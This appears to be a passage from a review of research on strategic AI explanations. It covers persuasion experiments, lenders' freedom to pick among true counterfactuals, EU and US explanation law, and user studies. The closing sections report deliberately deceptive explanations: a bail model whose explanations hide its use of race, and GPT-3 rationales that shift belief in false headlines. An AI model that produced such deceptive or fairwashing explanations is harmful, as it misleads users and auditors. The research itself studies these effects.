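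Where lying was impossible, 33% of senders' strategies were to show a red ball and send a blank for a blue one in both stages. This is again the right choice for a sender who isn't bound by a promise, but it tells the receiver the ball's color every time. Fréchette and colleagues call such senders "commitment blind" because they behave under a binding promise as if they had made none.

The same mistake therefore leads blind senders to tell the receiver nothing when they can lie and everything when they can't. Aversion to lying would not produce this pattern, because it would make senders who can lie more informative.

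Receivers' mistakes explain at most part of the gap. Fréchette and colleagues estimated which policy would have earned a sender the most from the receivers in their sample, who were harder to convince than ideal ones. That policy's informativeness was 0.60 when senders could lie and 0.75 when they couldn't. On average, senders who couldn't lie were about as informative as the best-earning policy, while those who could lie revealed far less than it would have.

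The researchers also built a statistical model in which senders choose among four typical strategies and both sides make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. It reproduced 70% to 80% of the gap. They had taken the typical strategies from the same data, so the good fit is not independent evidence. The experiment also cannot show why some senders were blind. They may have misunderstood what commitment does, misjudged the receivers, or copied their plan for the second stage into the first.

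### What this suggests about banning false explanations

The experiment suggests that a ban on false explanations would help users even if developers were already bound to a published policy. Under the sender's best plan in theory, a receiver earns an average of $1.33 a round, the same as she would by ignoring all messages. But senders are often commitment-blind, and a sender who makes this mistake leaves her with $1.33 if he can lie and the full $2 if he can't.

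Companies may not make this mistake for long. A developer that understood commitment could obey the ban on lying and still pool cases by staying silent about some of them. In the group with 80% commitment and no lying, 23% of strategies pooled cases this way about as well as the theory allows, and their informativeness was only 0.57.

Banning false messages mattered most when commitment was weak. At 20% commitment, informativeness was 0.90 with the ban and 0.00 without it, close to the predicted 1 and 0. This is probably the more realistic comparison for AI products, since users seldom know the rule behind an explanation and developers can change it. But the experiment's software blocked every false message, which no regulator could do. Senders also had only one fact to reveal. An explanation that can draw on dozens of true facts leaves much more room for selection, as in the example of the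 clinician who saw two signs out of five.

### How receivers read the messages

Receivers took the sender's level of commitment into account. At 20% commitment, the plan the sender had announced hardly affected their guesses after a "red" message. At full commitment, they guessed red much more often when the plan made a "red" message good evidence for red.

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in the *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"*, examined receivers more closely in a simpler version of the game with 70 students, full commitment and no blank message. When the evidence made red at least as likely as blue, an ideal receiver would always guess red, but these receivers did so only 57% of the time. When the evidence pointed to blue, they guessed red 11% of the time.

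The colour of the message also affected them separately from what it proved.

| Correct probability that the ball is red | Guessed red after a "red" message | Guessed red after a "blue" message |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 62% | 38% |
| Under 50% | 21% | 5% |

In the theory, the wording of a label does not influence a receiver who knows the policy. These receivers could see the policy, but the wording still influenced them somewhat. If this happens when people judge the colour of a ball, a developer can probably gain something from confident wording even when users know how often it is wrong.

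Nearly nine in ten receivers made at least 80% of their guesses as if they guessed red only when the evidence exceeded a personal threshold. A quarter had thresholds within 5 percentage points of what the same analysis would give for an ideal receiver. Of the others, some demanded too much evidence and some too little. In the main treatment closest to cheap talk, which allowed false messages and had 20% commitment, every receiver who departed from the ideal was too easily convinced. Senders in that treatment told them nothing useful, so it would have been safer to be too sceptical.

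Receivers did benefit from demanding more evidence when the sender knew about the demand. In another version, with 72 students, the receiver earned $2 for correctly guessing blue but only 67 cents for correctly guessing red, so she should guess red only when its probability is at least 75%. The researchers measured informativeness here by how much higher an ideal receiver's belief in red would be, on average, when the ball was red than when it was blue. This difference rose from 0.30 in the original game to 0.42, while the theory predicted a rise from 0.25 to 0.63. Senders therefore gave tougher receivers better evidence, as the developer does for more cautious clinicians, but the improvement was only about a third of what the theory predicted.

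### Testing for Bayes' rule directly

In these games, a receiver may err because she misunderstands the evidence or because she distrusts the sender. Tang and Ho (2021), in *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design*, avoided the second possibility by playing the sender themselves. They recruited 400 online workers to answer 20 questions each. In each question, a computer picked one of two urns, X or Y, and drew a ball from it. The worker knew each urn's chance of being picked and its share of red balls, saw the ball, and earned 3 cents for guessing the right urn.

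Half of the workers knew that urn X had a 20% chance of being picked, and the other half knew that it had a 40% chance. Tang and Ho chose the contents of the urns so that a red ball led to the same set of correct posteriors in both groups, from 20% to 90%. For example, if all the balls in X are red, a red ball makes the two urns equally likely when 25% of the balls in Y are red in the first group and 67% in the second. Workers who followed Bayes' rule would behave identically in both groups. If they also always chose the likelier urn, the share choosing X would jump as the posterior passed 50%.

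Instead, the two groups behaved differently at the same posteriors, and the share choosing X rose gradually, in an S-shape. Tang and Ho fitted a model in which workers hold beliefs somewhere between the correct posterior and a reference point and choose inconsistently, much like the conservative and inconsistent users in the previous section. On data not used for fitting, its error was 0.051 in the first group and 0.042 in the second. The Bayesian model's error was 0.123 in both, even though it also allowed for some workers who guess at random.

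The test can't completely isolate the effect of the prior. The urns had to contain different mixtures to produce the same posterior from different priors, and some percentages may be harder to reason about than others. Tang and Ho accept that other ways of presenting the same evidence might give different results. People may also think harder when more than 3 cents is at stake.

In theory, a sender who wanted workers in the group with the 40% prior to choose X should aim for a posterior of exactly 50%, by making 67% of the balls in Y red. Given how these workers responded, he would have done best with a posterior between 60% and 70%, which means making only 29% to 44% of the balls in Y red. He would therefore have had to provide better evidence, as Feng and colleagues proved for users who choose inconsistently.

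### Signals designed for real people

Human inconsistency did not protect users in the next experiment. In *Encoding Human Behavior in Information Design through Deep Learning* (2023), Yu, Tang and colleagues first had 100 online workers each make 20 decisions about whether to buy a product of unknown quality. The workers saw the result of an inspection, and they knew how reliable it was and how often products were good. On decisions set aside for testing, a model that assumed perfectly Bayesian buyers predicted 56% correctly, hardly better than a coin toss. The kind of model that Tang and Ho had used predicted 73.5% correctly, and a neural network trained on the workers' choices predicted 77%.

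For each model, Yu and colleagues calculated the inspection policy that should produce the most sales. They randomly assigned 200 new workers to one of these three policies or to a randomly generated one.

| Inspection policy | Share of products bought | Buyers' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.489 | 0.663 |
| Best against Bayesian buyers | 0.524 | 0.634 |
| Best against the Tang and Ho model | 0.621 | 0.565 |
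| Best against the neural network's model | 0.667 | 0.532 |

The textbook policy sold only slightly more than random inspections did. Learning how people actually respond raised sales by 14 percentage points over the textbook policy. Buyers scored highest under random inspections, lower under the textbook policy, and lowest under the policy learned from their behaviour. Yu and colleagues note that this is expected when the seller wants a sale regardless of quality, and call it a reason to consider regulation. They also suggest adding random noise to the behavioural data to limit how precisely a sender can exploit it.

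This seems to contradict Tang and Ho's result, where a sender who knew people's habits would have offered better evidence. The results may differ because of what each sender could exploit. Tang and Ho's sender could choose among only eight pairs of urns for each prior. In the buying experiment, the priors and payoffs kept changing, and the neural network could learn any pattern in people's choices, including a tendency to overestimate what a good inspection result proved. In theory, these are the errors that leave users worse off. The reported averages fit this explanation but can't confirm it.

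The researchers did this with only 2,000 decisions from 100 people. A company that records how its users respond to explanations could do it on a much larger scale.

### Learning to persuade

Nguyen's experiment gives a more favourable picture of the receivers. The sender gets two red cards and three blue ones and puts each card in its own envelope, which can be red or blue. The computer picks an envelope at random, and the receiver guesses the colour of the card inside. She has seen how the sender filled the envelopes, so she can work out the odds by counting. The sender earns money if the receiver guesses red.

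The textbook plan would put both red cards and two of the blue ones in red envelopes, so a receiver who sees a red envelope has even odds of being right if she guesses red. Since real receivers don't reliably guess red at even odds, the best plan in practice is to put only one blue card with the two red ones. Guessing red is then right two times in three, and the sender wins 60% of the rounds, compared with 40% if he sorts the cards honestly.

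Nguyen's receivers behaved as the theory predicts in 91% of rounds, while the Bayesian model predicted the online buyers' behavior only 56% of the time. The gap probably has several causes. Nguyen's receivers counted envelopes instead of combining percentages, saw the same few arrangements repeatedly, and played 80 paid rounds. Users might reason better about an AI explanation if the product showed them that 30 of the last 60 flagged patients had needed treatment, instead of giving them error rates to combine.

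The senders had more trouble. In pilot sessions with 16 paid rounds and six possible strategies, they seemed to choose at random. Nguyen then cut the choice to four strategies and showed senders how much each had earned them on average. Among the 84 students who played this version, the share of senders using the best strategy rose to about 70% by the last round. Senders therefore needed long practice and clear feedback to persuade well. Students rarely get either, but a developer can get both by trying several explanation policies on thousands of users.

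Au and Li (2018) made the sender's task easier in an experiment that Fréchette and colleagues describe. Senders chose the receiver's posteriors directly, so nobody had to apply Bayes' rule. Behaviour still departed from the standard theory in some ways. Au and Li's model adds reciprocity, the tendency to reward or punish others for how they behave. If receivers punish a sender for an unfair policy, errors in updating can't fully explain resistance to persuasion.

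*Incentives or Persuasion?* (Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov, 2019) compared persuading people to act with paying them to. Senders did better with information than with money, because receivers were more demanding about payments than about information. If this holds outside the laboratory, a company may find it cheaper to redesign an explanation than to offer a discount.

### Withheld evidence and messages in people's own words

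Real explainers often choose which evidence to show after they have seen it. Full unraveling requires users to treat silence as bad news, and people often don't. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, report that in earlier experiments with a single relevant fact, senders frequently withheld unfavourable information and receivers stayed too optimistic about what was withheld. Fréchette and colleagues cite field studies of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades in which unraveling also failed.

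*Persuasion Bias in Science* tests a subtler kind of selection. Players acting as researchers can use private information to pick a favourable sample, and players acting as evaluators decide whether to approve the result. The researchers behaved as the theory predicts, but the evaluators departed from it significantly. The researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

Messages in natural language may involve motives that are absent from experiments with coloured balls. In *Truth Is (Wrongly) Believed To Be More Persuasive* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025), senders recorded true and false video messages about news events, and wrongly expected their true messages to be more believable. Most told the truth when their task was to persuade, even though they had a financial incentive to lie, but most lied when persuasion was not their task. Many were therefore honest because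 they mistakenly believed that true messages are more persuasive, and a developer that measured which explanations its users believed could discover the mistake.

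## Analyses of how much choice explanation methods leave the provider

In a laboratory game, the experimenter decides which messages the sender may use. A lender usually gets its explanations from a post-hoc method, so it has a choice only if sound methods give different reasons for the same decision. Researchers who run several methods on one decision often do get different reasons, and they can't use the usual checks to decide which to prefer.

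### Two true explanations of one refusal

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a lender approves anyone with at least 60 points and an applicant has 55. She would gain one point for every $300 she paid off the lender's own credit card, and five points for keeping $4,000 in one of the lender's savings accounts. The lender could give her either of these counterfactuals:

- You would have got the loan if you had owed $1,500 less on your card.
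- You would have got the loan if you had kept $4,000 in a savings account with us.

A lender's customer has $4,000 at another bank, where it earns 4% interest, and owes money on the lender's credit card, which charges 20%. If she uses $1,500 of her savings to pay off card debt, she saves $300 a year in card interest and loses $60 in savings interest, a net gain of $240. If the lender's savings account pays 1%, moving all $4,000 there costs her $120 a year. The lender would still rather tell her about the savings account, because it gains a cheap deposit if she moves her savings and loses card interest if she pays off the debt.

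A check would find both explanations correct, because the lender's system approves her after either change. Requiring the lender to give the smallest sufficient change would determine which one it gives only if someone also decided how to measure size. Paying off the debt is the smaller change in dollars, but a method may instead divide each change by how much that feature typically varies between applicants. If card debt typically varies by $1,000 and savings by $8,000, the debt repayment measures 1.5 and the deposit 0.5, so the deposit is the smaller change.

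Providers have a similar choice with real credit data. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) took one refused applicant from an Australian dataset with 14 features and listed the counterfactuals that different methods produced. One method changed only the applicant's other investments, and another changed only the bank account entry. A third changed length of residence, job status, time in employment and savings. They conclude that a provider can get any feature into the explanation by switching methods. For this applicant, that is true only because one method changed all 14 features at once, including sex. The other methods together changed ten. However, they also cite a larger study by Brughmans and colleagues, who found that a provider could often include or exclude a particular feature across several datasets and models.

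Different methods can give different explanations for the same case, and a single method can also return many. Researchers call this the disagreement problem. The choice among these explanations need not be strategic. Goethals and colleagues cite research by Krishna and colleagues, who found that most developers rely on arbitrary rules of thumb, such as personal preference.

### The case against post-hoc explanations

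Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, had already based an argument on this ambiguity, starting from the interests of the people involved. When a company debugs its own model, everyone wants the most informative explanation. When a bank refuses a loan, the customer may use its explanation to claim discrimination, so the bank has an incentive to give her one that she can't contest. Bordt and colleagues call debugging a cooperative context and the loan refusal an adversarial one. They count medical software as mostly cooperative, because its makers work closely with doctors. That may overstate the cooperation, since the fee-earning developer in the clinic example agreed with the clinician about only some patients.

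They then identify two main legal purposes for explanations, building trust and enabling people to act, for example by contesting a decision or doing better next time. Both require the explanation to be true. Trust also requires repeated dealings, but a rejected applicant may deal with the bank only once.

The provider can pick from many plausible explanations. In a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each applicant. Methods that score each feature's influence also disagree with each other. The researchers ran four of them on the same person and the same model, which predicted whether people earned over $50,000. SHAP, a widely used method, gave a lot of weight to age, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the most to capital gains. Most methods also have settings that affect the result.

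The provider can also change the explanations by choosing a different model. On data about diabetes patients, a linear regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could give quite different reasons for a prediction they agreed on. On the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated for a typical applicant using one model still worked on another model that was almost as accurate.

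The explanations some methods give also depend on whom they compare the applicant with. SHAP takes the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of a reference group, and divides it among the features. In a simple points system, each feature's share is the applicant's points for it minus the group's average points for it. If an applicant has 20 points for income and 10 for time in her job, income's share is 20 minus the group's average for income, and job time's share is 10 minus the group's average for job time.

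| Reference group | Average points for income | Average points for time in job | Her shortfall on income | Her shortfall on time in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 38 | 18 | 18 | 8 |
| Applicants who only just passed | 25 | 25 | 5 | 15 |

Income is the main reason in one comparison and time in the job in the other. Both calculations are correct.

Nobody has a true explanation to check these explanations against. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no single "true internal reason" for its output, so even an expert who took it apart couldn't find one. Researchers can reject a method that fails basic tests, for instance because its explanations hardly depend on the model. But they can't show which of two reasonable explanations is more correct, just as they can't for two sensible ways of sorting customers into groups. Looking reasonable is also weak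 evidence that an explanation reflects what the model learned. On breast cancer data, SHAP's explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from its explanations of a model trained on random labels.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that in adversarial contexts, post-hoc explanations of individual decisions are either trivial or harmful. Their experiments, which used standard methods on small public datasets, show that a provider can choose which explanation to give. They didn't observe any bank doing this.

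The conclusion also matters more for some purposes than others. Ambiguity is a serious problem for someone who suspects discrimination, because the provider may be able to find an innocent reason for almost any refusal. For someone who only wants the loan, a valid counterfactual is still useful. The applicant who moves her savings will get her loan if the lender keeps its rule, though she may miss an easier way to get it. Unlike the clinician, who could draw an inference when developers hid their test results, she can't infer from the lender's silence that an easier way exists, because she doesn't know what else the lender could have told her.

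Goethals and colleagues list three main motives for exploiting the choice: avoiding liability, promoting the provider's own beliefs and increasing profits, as in the savings account example. The most studied way of avoiding liability is fairwashing, or giving the false impression that a model is fair. Providers can also design explanations to conceal what a model uses. But Goethals and colleagues are mainly concerned with providers whose explanations remain technically correct, which would make misconduct much harder to prove. Their 2023 paper warns of what might happen as these methods spread, and its list describes possible scenarios rather than documented cases.

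### Could a regulator remove the choice?

A regulator could require every lender to use the same explanation method, but it would also have to fix the method's settings and reference group. Some methods involve chance, and Goethals and colleagues point out that a provider could rerun such a method until it liked the result, so the regulator would have to control that too. The lender would still choose the model. Bordt and colleagues doubt that an examiner could show that a well-performing model was wrongly designed, even with full access to the code and data.

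A prescribed method would still bind the lender before it saw the applicant's case, as in the persuasion models. This would make the lender's explanations more credible, but not necessarily more useful to the applicant.

Lenders could instead be required to give several explanations. In the invented example, hearing both counterfactuals would solve the applicant's problem. But when there are more than 100 counterfactuals, someone still has to choose which few to show her.

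Another reply is to replace the complicated model with one simple enough to read, such as a short table of points. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues expected such models to be harder to manipulate, though they knew of no research on them in adversarial settings. But simplicity alone doesn't remove the choice, because a lender can keep a simple rule secret and pick which true reasons to reveal, as Zhong and colleagues proposed in 2025. In the savings example, the points system was simple, and the lender had a choice only because the applicant couldn't see it.

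Bordt and colleagues see more promise in tests by outsiders. An examiner who can submit made-up applications and see the decisions can compare approval rates between groups, using data that the lender didn't select. They argue that such an examiner should ignore the lender's explanations, since the lender has no incentive to choose ones that reveal discrimination. They warn that thorough testing takes staff and money, and that it isn't yet clear which legal requirements an examiner could check this way.

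This makes explanations redundant for the examiner, who can run thousands of applications through the model, but not for an applicant who has one refusal and no access to the model.

### What a regulator should ask a lender to explain

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, study a regulator who lets a lender keep its complicated model but decides what the lender must explain about it. Both want accurate predictions, but the regulator also has another goal, such as a smaller difference between two groups' scores. She can't examine the whole model, so she sees only a summary, a linear regression of the model's scores on a few variables. She sets the coefficients this summary must have, and the lender chooses its preferred model among those that comply. Blattner and colleagues prove that the lender then follows the regulator's preferences in the part of the model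 the summary covers and its own in the rest.

In Blattner and colleagues' model, the regulator should build the summary from the variables that best predict where she and the lender disagree. If she is worried about a difference between groups, these are the variables that best predict which group a person belongs to, even if they predict repayment poorly. Many existing explanation tools instead try to describe as much of a model's average behaviour as possible, and Blattner and colleagues prove that this is generally not the best choice for a regulator.

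One of their examples is a company that lets a manager design a system for scoring job applicants. Suppose half of applicants have a degree, which adds 10 points, and a fifth have a gap in their employment history, which subtracts 10 points. The two are unrelated. The variance in scores due to degrees is 10² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25, and the variance due to gaps is 10² × 0.2 × 0.8 = 16. If the company can see only one variable, the best overall summary is the effect of a degree, which accounts for 61% of the variation.

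Now suppose that half of applicants are women, that 40% of women and no men have a gap, and that degrees are equally common among women and men. Women then score 4 points lower on average, entirely because of the gaps. A summary of gaps would show the whole problem, even though it describes less of the system than the summary of degrees, which would show none of it. The company could halve the difference by telling the manager to halve the penalty.

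By the same reasoning, the regulator does better to allow a complicated model and control its summary if the difference between her ideal model and the lender's is easier to summarise than her ideal model itself. Requiring a simple model is better only if that difference is very large or hard to capture in a few variables.

Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 credit files of Americans who opened a credit card in 2012. They trained models on 518 variables to predict whether each person would default within two years, and approved anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%. The regulator wanted a smaller difference between minority and other applicants, and her summary could cover five variables. The researchers measured the results on files they had not used for training.

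| Model | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Gap in predicted repayment (percentage points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated, no restriction | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |
| Complicated, best overall summary | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complicated, summary aimed at the gap | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |

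The targeted summary almost eliminated the gap in approvals, with hardly any more prediction error than the best overall summary. It didn't eliminate the gap in predicted repayment, which could still affect the terms people are offered. The regulator's own simple model had a slightly smaller gap in predicted repayment but was much less accurate.

Targeting made less difference in a second test, where the regulator cared about how well the model predicted defaults in a recession. The prediction error was 0.1564 with the best overall summary and 0.1555 with the targeted one, compared with 0.1752 for the regulator's simple model.

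These results come from models that the researchers trained themselves, so they don't show how real lenders would respond. The researchers also had to infer race and ethnicity from names and addresses. In the theory, the lender cares only about accuracy, but a lender that wanted to exclude a minority might do so through the part of its model that the summary doesn't cover. The regulator must also know what misconduct she is looking for, because a summary aimed at one problem may miss another.

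In this approach, the person receiving the explanation decides what it must cover, a choice usually left to the provider. An individual applicant can't make that choice, so she depends on what the law requires lenders to tell her.

### What the law requires

None of the three main legal duties in Europe and the United States prescribes an explanation method.

| Duty | Who can get an explanation | What the law fixes about its content |
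|---|---|---|
| EU data-protection law | People subject to fully automated decisions with serious effects on them | It must describe how the system really used their data |
| Article 86 of the EU AI Act | People seriously affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems | It must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US adverse-action notices | People whom a lender turns down | It must give the main reasons, and these must be ones the lender really used |

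When Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022, lawyers disagreed about whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave people a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good, and argued that trade secrecy allowed it to tell her nothing more.

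The Court held that people in her position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A mathematical formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because neither is short and clear enough to understand. A company that claims trade secrecy must hand the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

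The words "actually applied" rule out invented reasons, but they leave open which true reasons a company gives. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell people to what extent different data would have led to a different result. That sounds like a counterfactual explanation, and Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 of those per applicant. Both counterfactuals in the savings example seem to fit the Court's description. The applicant might reply that the right exists mainly to let people contest decisions, and that advice to open a savings account doesn't help her do that. The ruling doesn't address this point.

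Article 86 of the AI Act covers more decisions. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, the article applies even when a human makes the decision using an AI system's output, and the company that uses the system, not its supplier, must provide the explanation. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use.

As of December 2026, it is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks up the changes the EU made to the Act in July 2026. The general starting date is still 2 August 2026, and the amendment doesn't postpone Article 86 by name, so on a literal reading it already applies. But the amendment postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify uses such as credit scoring as high-risk, so a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain before then. Most systems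 already in use by the new date will also be exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle rejected credit applicants to the specific main reasons for the decision. Under the rule's official commentary, lenders that use a scoring system must give reasons based on factors the system actually scored, and must include every main one. They don't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can simply list "length of employment".

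The commentary lets lenders choose how to identify the main reasons. It gives two acceptable methods: comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. These are the two reference groups in the points example above, where one comparison put income first and the other put time in the job first. A notice would probably list both factors if there were only two, but with dozens, the lender's choice of comparison can determine which ones the applicant hears about, because the commentary states that more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful.

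## Experiments with people who receive persuasive AI explanations

A lender that can choose which of two true reasons to give an applicant benefits from the choice only if the reason affects what the applicant does. Several experiments have tested whether explanations change people's decisions. Participants usually see a case and an AI's recommendation, and some also see an explanation, before they make a decision. The researchers know the right answers, so they can measure how often people are right as well as how often they follow the AI.

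### Stronger wording

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* reports an experiment in which 320 people, recruited online, each made 20 predictions. Half predicted whether a student would pass a class, and the other half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o supplied a prediction for every case and was correct for about 68% of the student cases and 74% of the income cases. One group of 80 participants saw only these predictions. Three other groups of 80 also read explanations, which were neutral for one group, somewhat persuasive for another and extremely persuasive for the third. Participants learned the correct answer after each decision.

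Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large 44% of the time). The researchers had predicted that stronger persuasion would make people follow the AI more and decide worse. The groups did differ in how often they followed the AI (p = 0.03), but this didn't rise steadily with stronger wording. People given neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more than people given none. The somewhat persuasive style's effect was just short of significant, and the extremely persuasive style had a smaller effect, perhaps because participants found its exaggerated arguments unconvincing. The type of explanation accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how often people followed the AI.

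People followed a mostly correct AI more often without becoming measurably more accurate, perhaps because the gain in accuracy was small. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time, and explanations make people follow it 5 percentage points more often whether it is right or wrong. In 100 decisions, they would gain 3.5 correct answers and lose 1.5, so their accuracy would rise by 2 percentage points. With 80 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain that small. Any gain may have been even smaller, because in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, the researchers found that explanations increased how often people followed wrong predictions at least as much as right ones, and sometimes more.

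Other unplanned analyses also counted slightly against persuasive wording. In groups of 80, 24 people with no explanation and 25 with a neutral one were more accurate than the AI, compared with 18 and 19 in the two persuasive groups. This difference could be due to chance. People also took significantly longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations, even though timing began only once the whole text had appeared.

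The experiment was a mild test of persuasion, because every explanation argued for the prediction GPT-4o had made. The fee-earning developer in the clinic example would want explanations that argued for treatment whether or not the patient needed it. Participants also found out after every decision whether the AI had been right, which users of real products often don't.

### Right advice and wrong advice

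In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues studied explanations in a setting closer to clinical practice. They gave 257 medical students in China 15 real cases each, with five possible diagnoses per case. A student divided 100 percentage points among the diagnoses, saw GPT-4o's advice, and then divided the points again. The advice was right 73.4% of the time. About half the students saw only the advice, while the rest also saw clinical reasons for it, such as the symptoms that supported a diagnosis. The payment rule rewarded students for stating their true beliefs, and better answers also increased a donation to patients.

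| | Average probability students gave the correct diagnosis | AI accuracy implied by their answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, no explanation | 87.4% | 83.9% |
| AI right, with explanation | 93.7% | 88.2% |
| AI wrong, no explanation | 14.3% | 75.8% |
| AI wrong, with explanation | 9.4% | 79.2% |

Explanations helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong. The size of the overall benefit is less clear, because the paper gives inconsistent figures. Its abstract puts the effects at +4.3 and −4.6 points and the introduction adds a net gain of 3.2, but weighting those two effects by the AI's accuracy gives only

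0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6 = 1.9 points

The figure of 3.2 comes from a different pair of effects in the main text, +6.0 and −4.4. The averages in the table above imply +6.3 and −4.9, for a net gain of 3.3. All three versions show a small overall benefit, which depends on the AI being right most of the time.

Khanna and colleagues argue that this pattern contradicts the standard theory, in which information can't make decisions worse. But under that theory, a user who understands the information is only guaranteed to do no worse on average. Anyone who relies on advice that is usually right will do worse in the cases where it is wrong. Since the students did better on average with explanations, the harm from wrong advice doesn't by itself show that they reasoned badly.

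The last column of the table is better evidence that they did. If the AI recommends a diagnosis to which a student had given probability p, and the AI's accuracy is a, Bayes' rule gives

new probability = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a) / 4)

The formula includes a 4 because it assumes that wrong recommendations are spread evenly over the other four diagnoses. If a student has no idea and gives each diagnosis 20%, the formula gives a new probability of exactly a, the AI's accuracy. She should therefore move to about 73%, and if she moves to 88%, she is treating the AI as 88% accurate. Khanna and colleagues used each student's answers to infer how accurate the student took the AI to be. The students overrated the AI even without explanations, and explanations added another three or four points.

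When the AI was right, some of this apparent overconfidence may have been reasonable, since a student who looked at the case again could find more evidence for the correct diagnosis. This doesn't justify overconfidence in wrong advice, because looking again should have made students more doubtful. They still treated the AI as more accurate than it was, and more so when it gave reasons.

The wrong recommendation itself caused most of the harm. Students who favoured the correct diagnosis before receiving wrong advice initially gave it a probability of about 80%. This fell to 36% after wrong advice alone and to 21% after wrong advice with an explanation. Among students who started with the wrong diagnosis and received right advice, explanations raised the probability they gave the correct one from 75% to 88%.

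Having the AI express uncertainty did not help either. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 3.1 points among students who saw a single recommended diagnosis and by 6.6 points among those who saw the AI's probabilities for several. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a convincing explanation makes an uncertain prediction look more certain than it is.

Explanations may have been worst for able students who were unsure of themselves. They gained 3.6 points from explanations when the AI was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong. The paper reports a net gain of 1.0 point for this group, but its formula gives a net loss of 0.7. The estimates for such small groups are too imprecise to show which figure is correct.

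Khanna and colleagues calculate that showing explanations only when the AI is more than 85% confident would raise the average gain from 3.2 points to 3.8, but they didn't test this policy. A missing explanation would then signal to users that the AI was unsure, and the calculation doesn't include how they would respond.

Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes another experiment, from Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington, in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed innovation proposals. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a plain recommendation to pass or reject a proposal brought the evaluators closer to the verdicts of four experts, but adding an explanation written by a language model removed this improvement. With explanations, evaluators became more willing to reject proposals when the AI recommended it,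 so they passed fewer weak ones but also rejected many more that the experts would have passed.

This result is harder to reconcile with the standard model, because a Bayesian evaluator who knew how the AI produced its explanations could have ignored them and still benefited from the plain recommendation. The result depends, however, on treating four experts' opinions as the right answers.

### Explanations meant to mislead

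*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) is an early demonstration of deliberate deception, which those experiments did not involve. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model for bail decisions that used defendants' race and gender. They showed 41 law students either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and asked whether the students would trust the model enough to deploy it.

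| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| An explanation that included race and gender | 10% |
| An explanation without race and gender | 70% |
| The same, with reasons the students considered relevant | 88% |

The relevant reasons included earlier missed court dates, which the real model didn't use. All three explanations still matched at least 97% of the model's decisions, because other facts about a defendant can reveal much of the same information as race. All three would therefore have passed a check of whether an explanation predicts the model's output. Each group had only about ten students, but the differences are too large to blame on sample size alone. Six other students explored the model through various explanations of their own choosing, and only one trusted it.

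Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested deception about facts. They had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, complete the phrases "This is true because" and "This is false because" for news headlines, which produced an honest and a deceptive explanation for each of 28. In the experiment, 589 Americans rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI verdict on each, and could then change their ratings. Some participants saw only the verdicts, and others also saw the explanations. Each person got a mixture of honest and deceptive verdicts, and learned about the deception only at the end.

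A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding reasons raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. As with the medical students, the explanation increased the error, but by less than the verdict alone had.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that false claims may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that honest explanations often confirm what a reader already thinks, which leaves little room for her rating to change, while deceptive ones more often contradict her. The comparison wasn't part of the registered plan, and it doesn't show that lies are more convincing than truths when both argue against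 what the reader believes.

Few of the characteristics that might have protected readers did so:

- People who scored higher on a test of resisting quick, intuitive answers were no less affected.
- People who trusted AI less were less affected by bare deceptive verdicts, but adding reasons influenced them just as much as it did everyone else.
- People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation.

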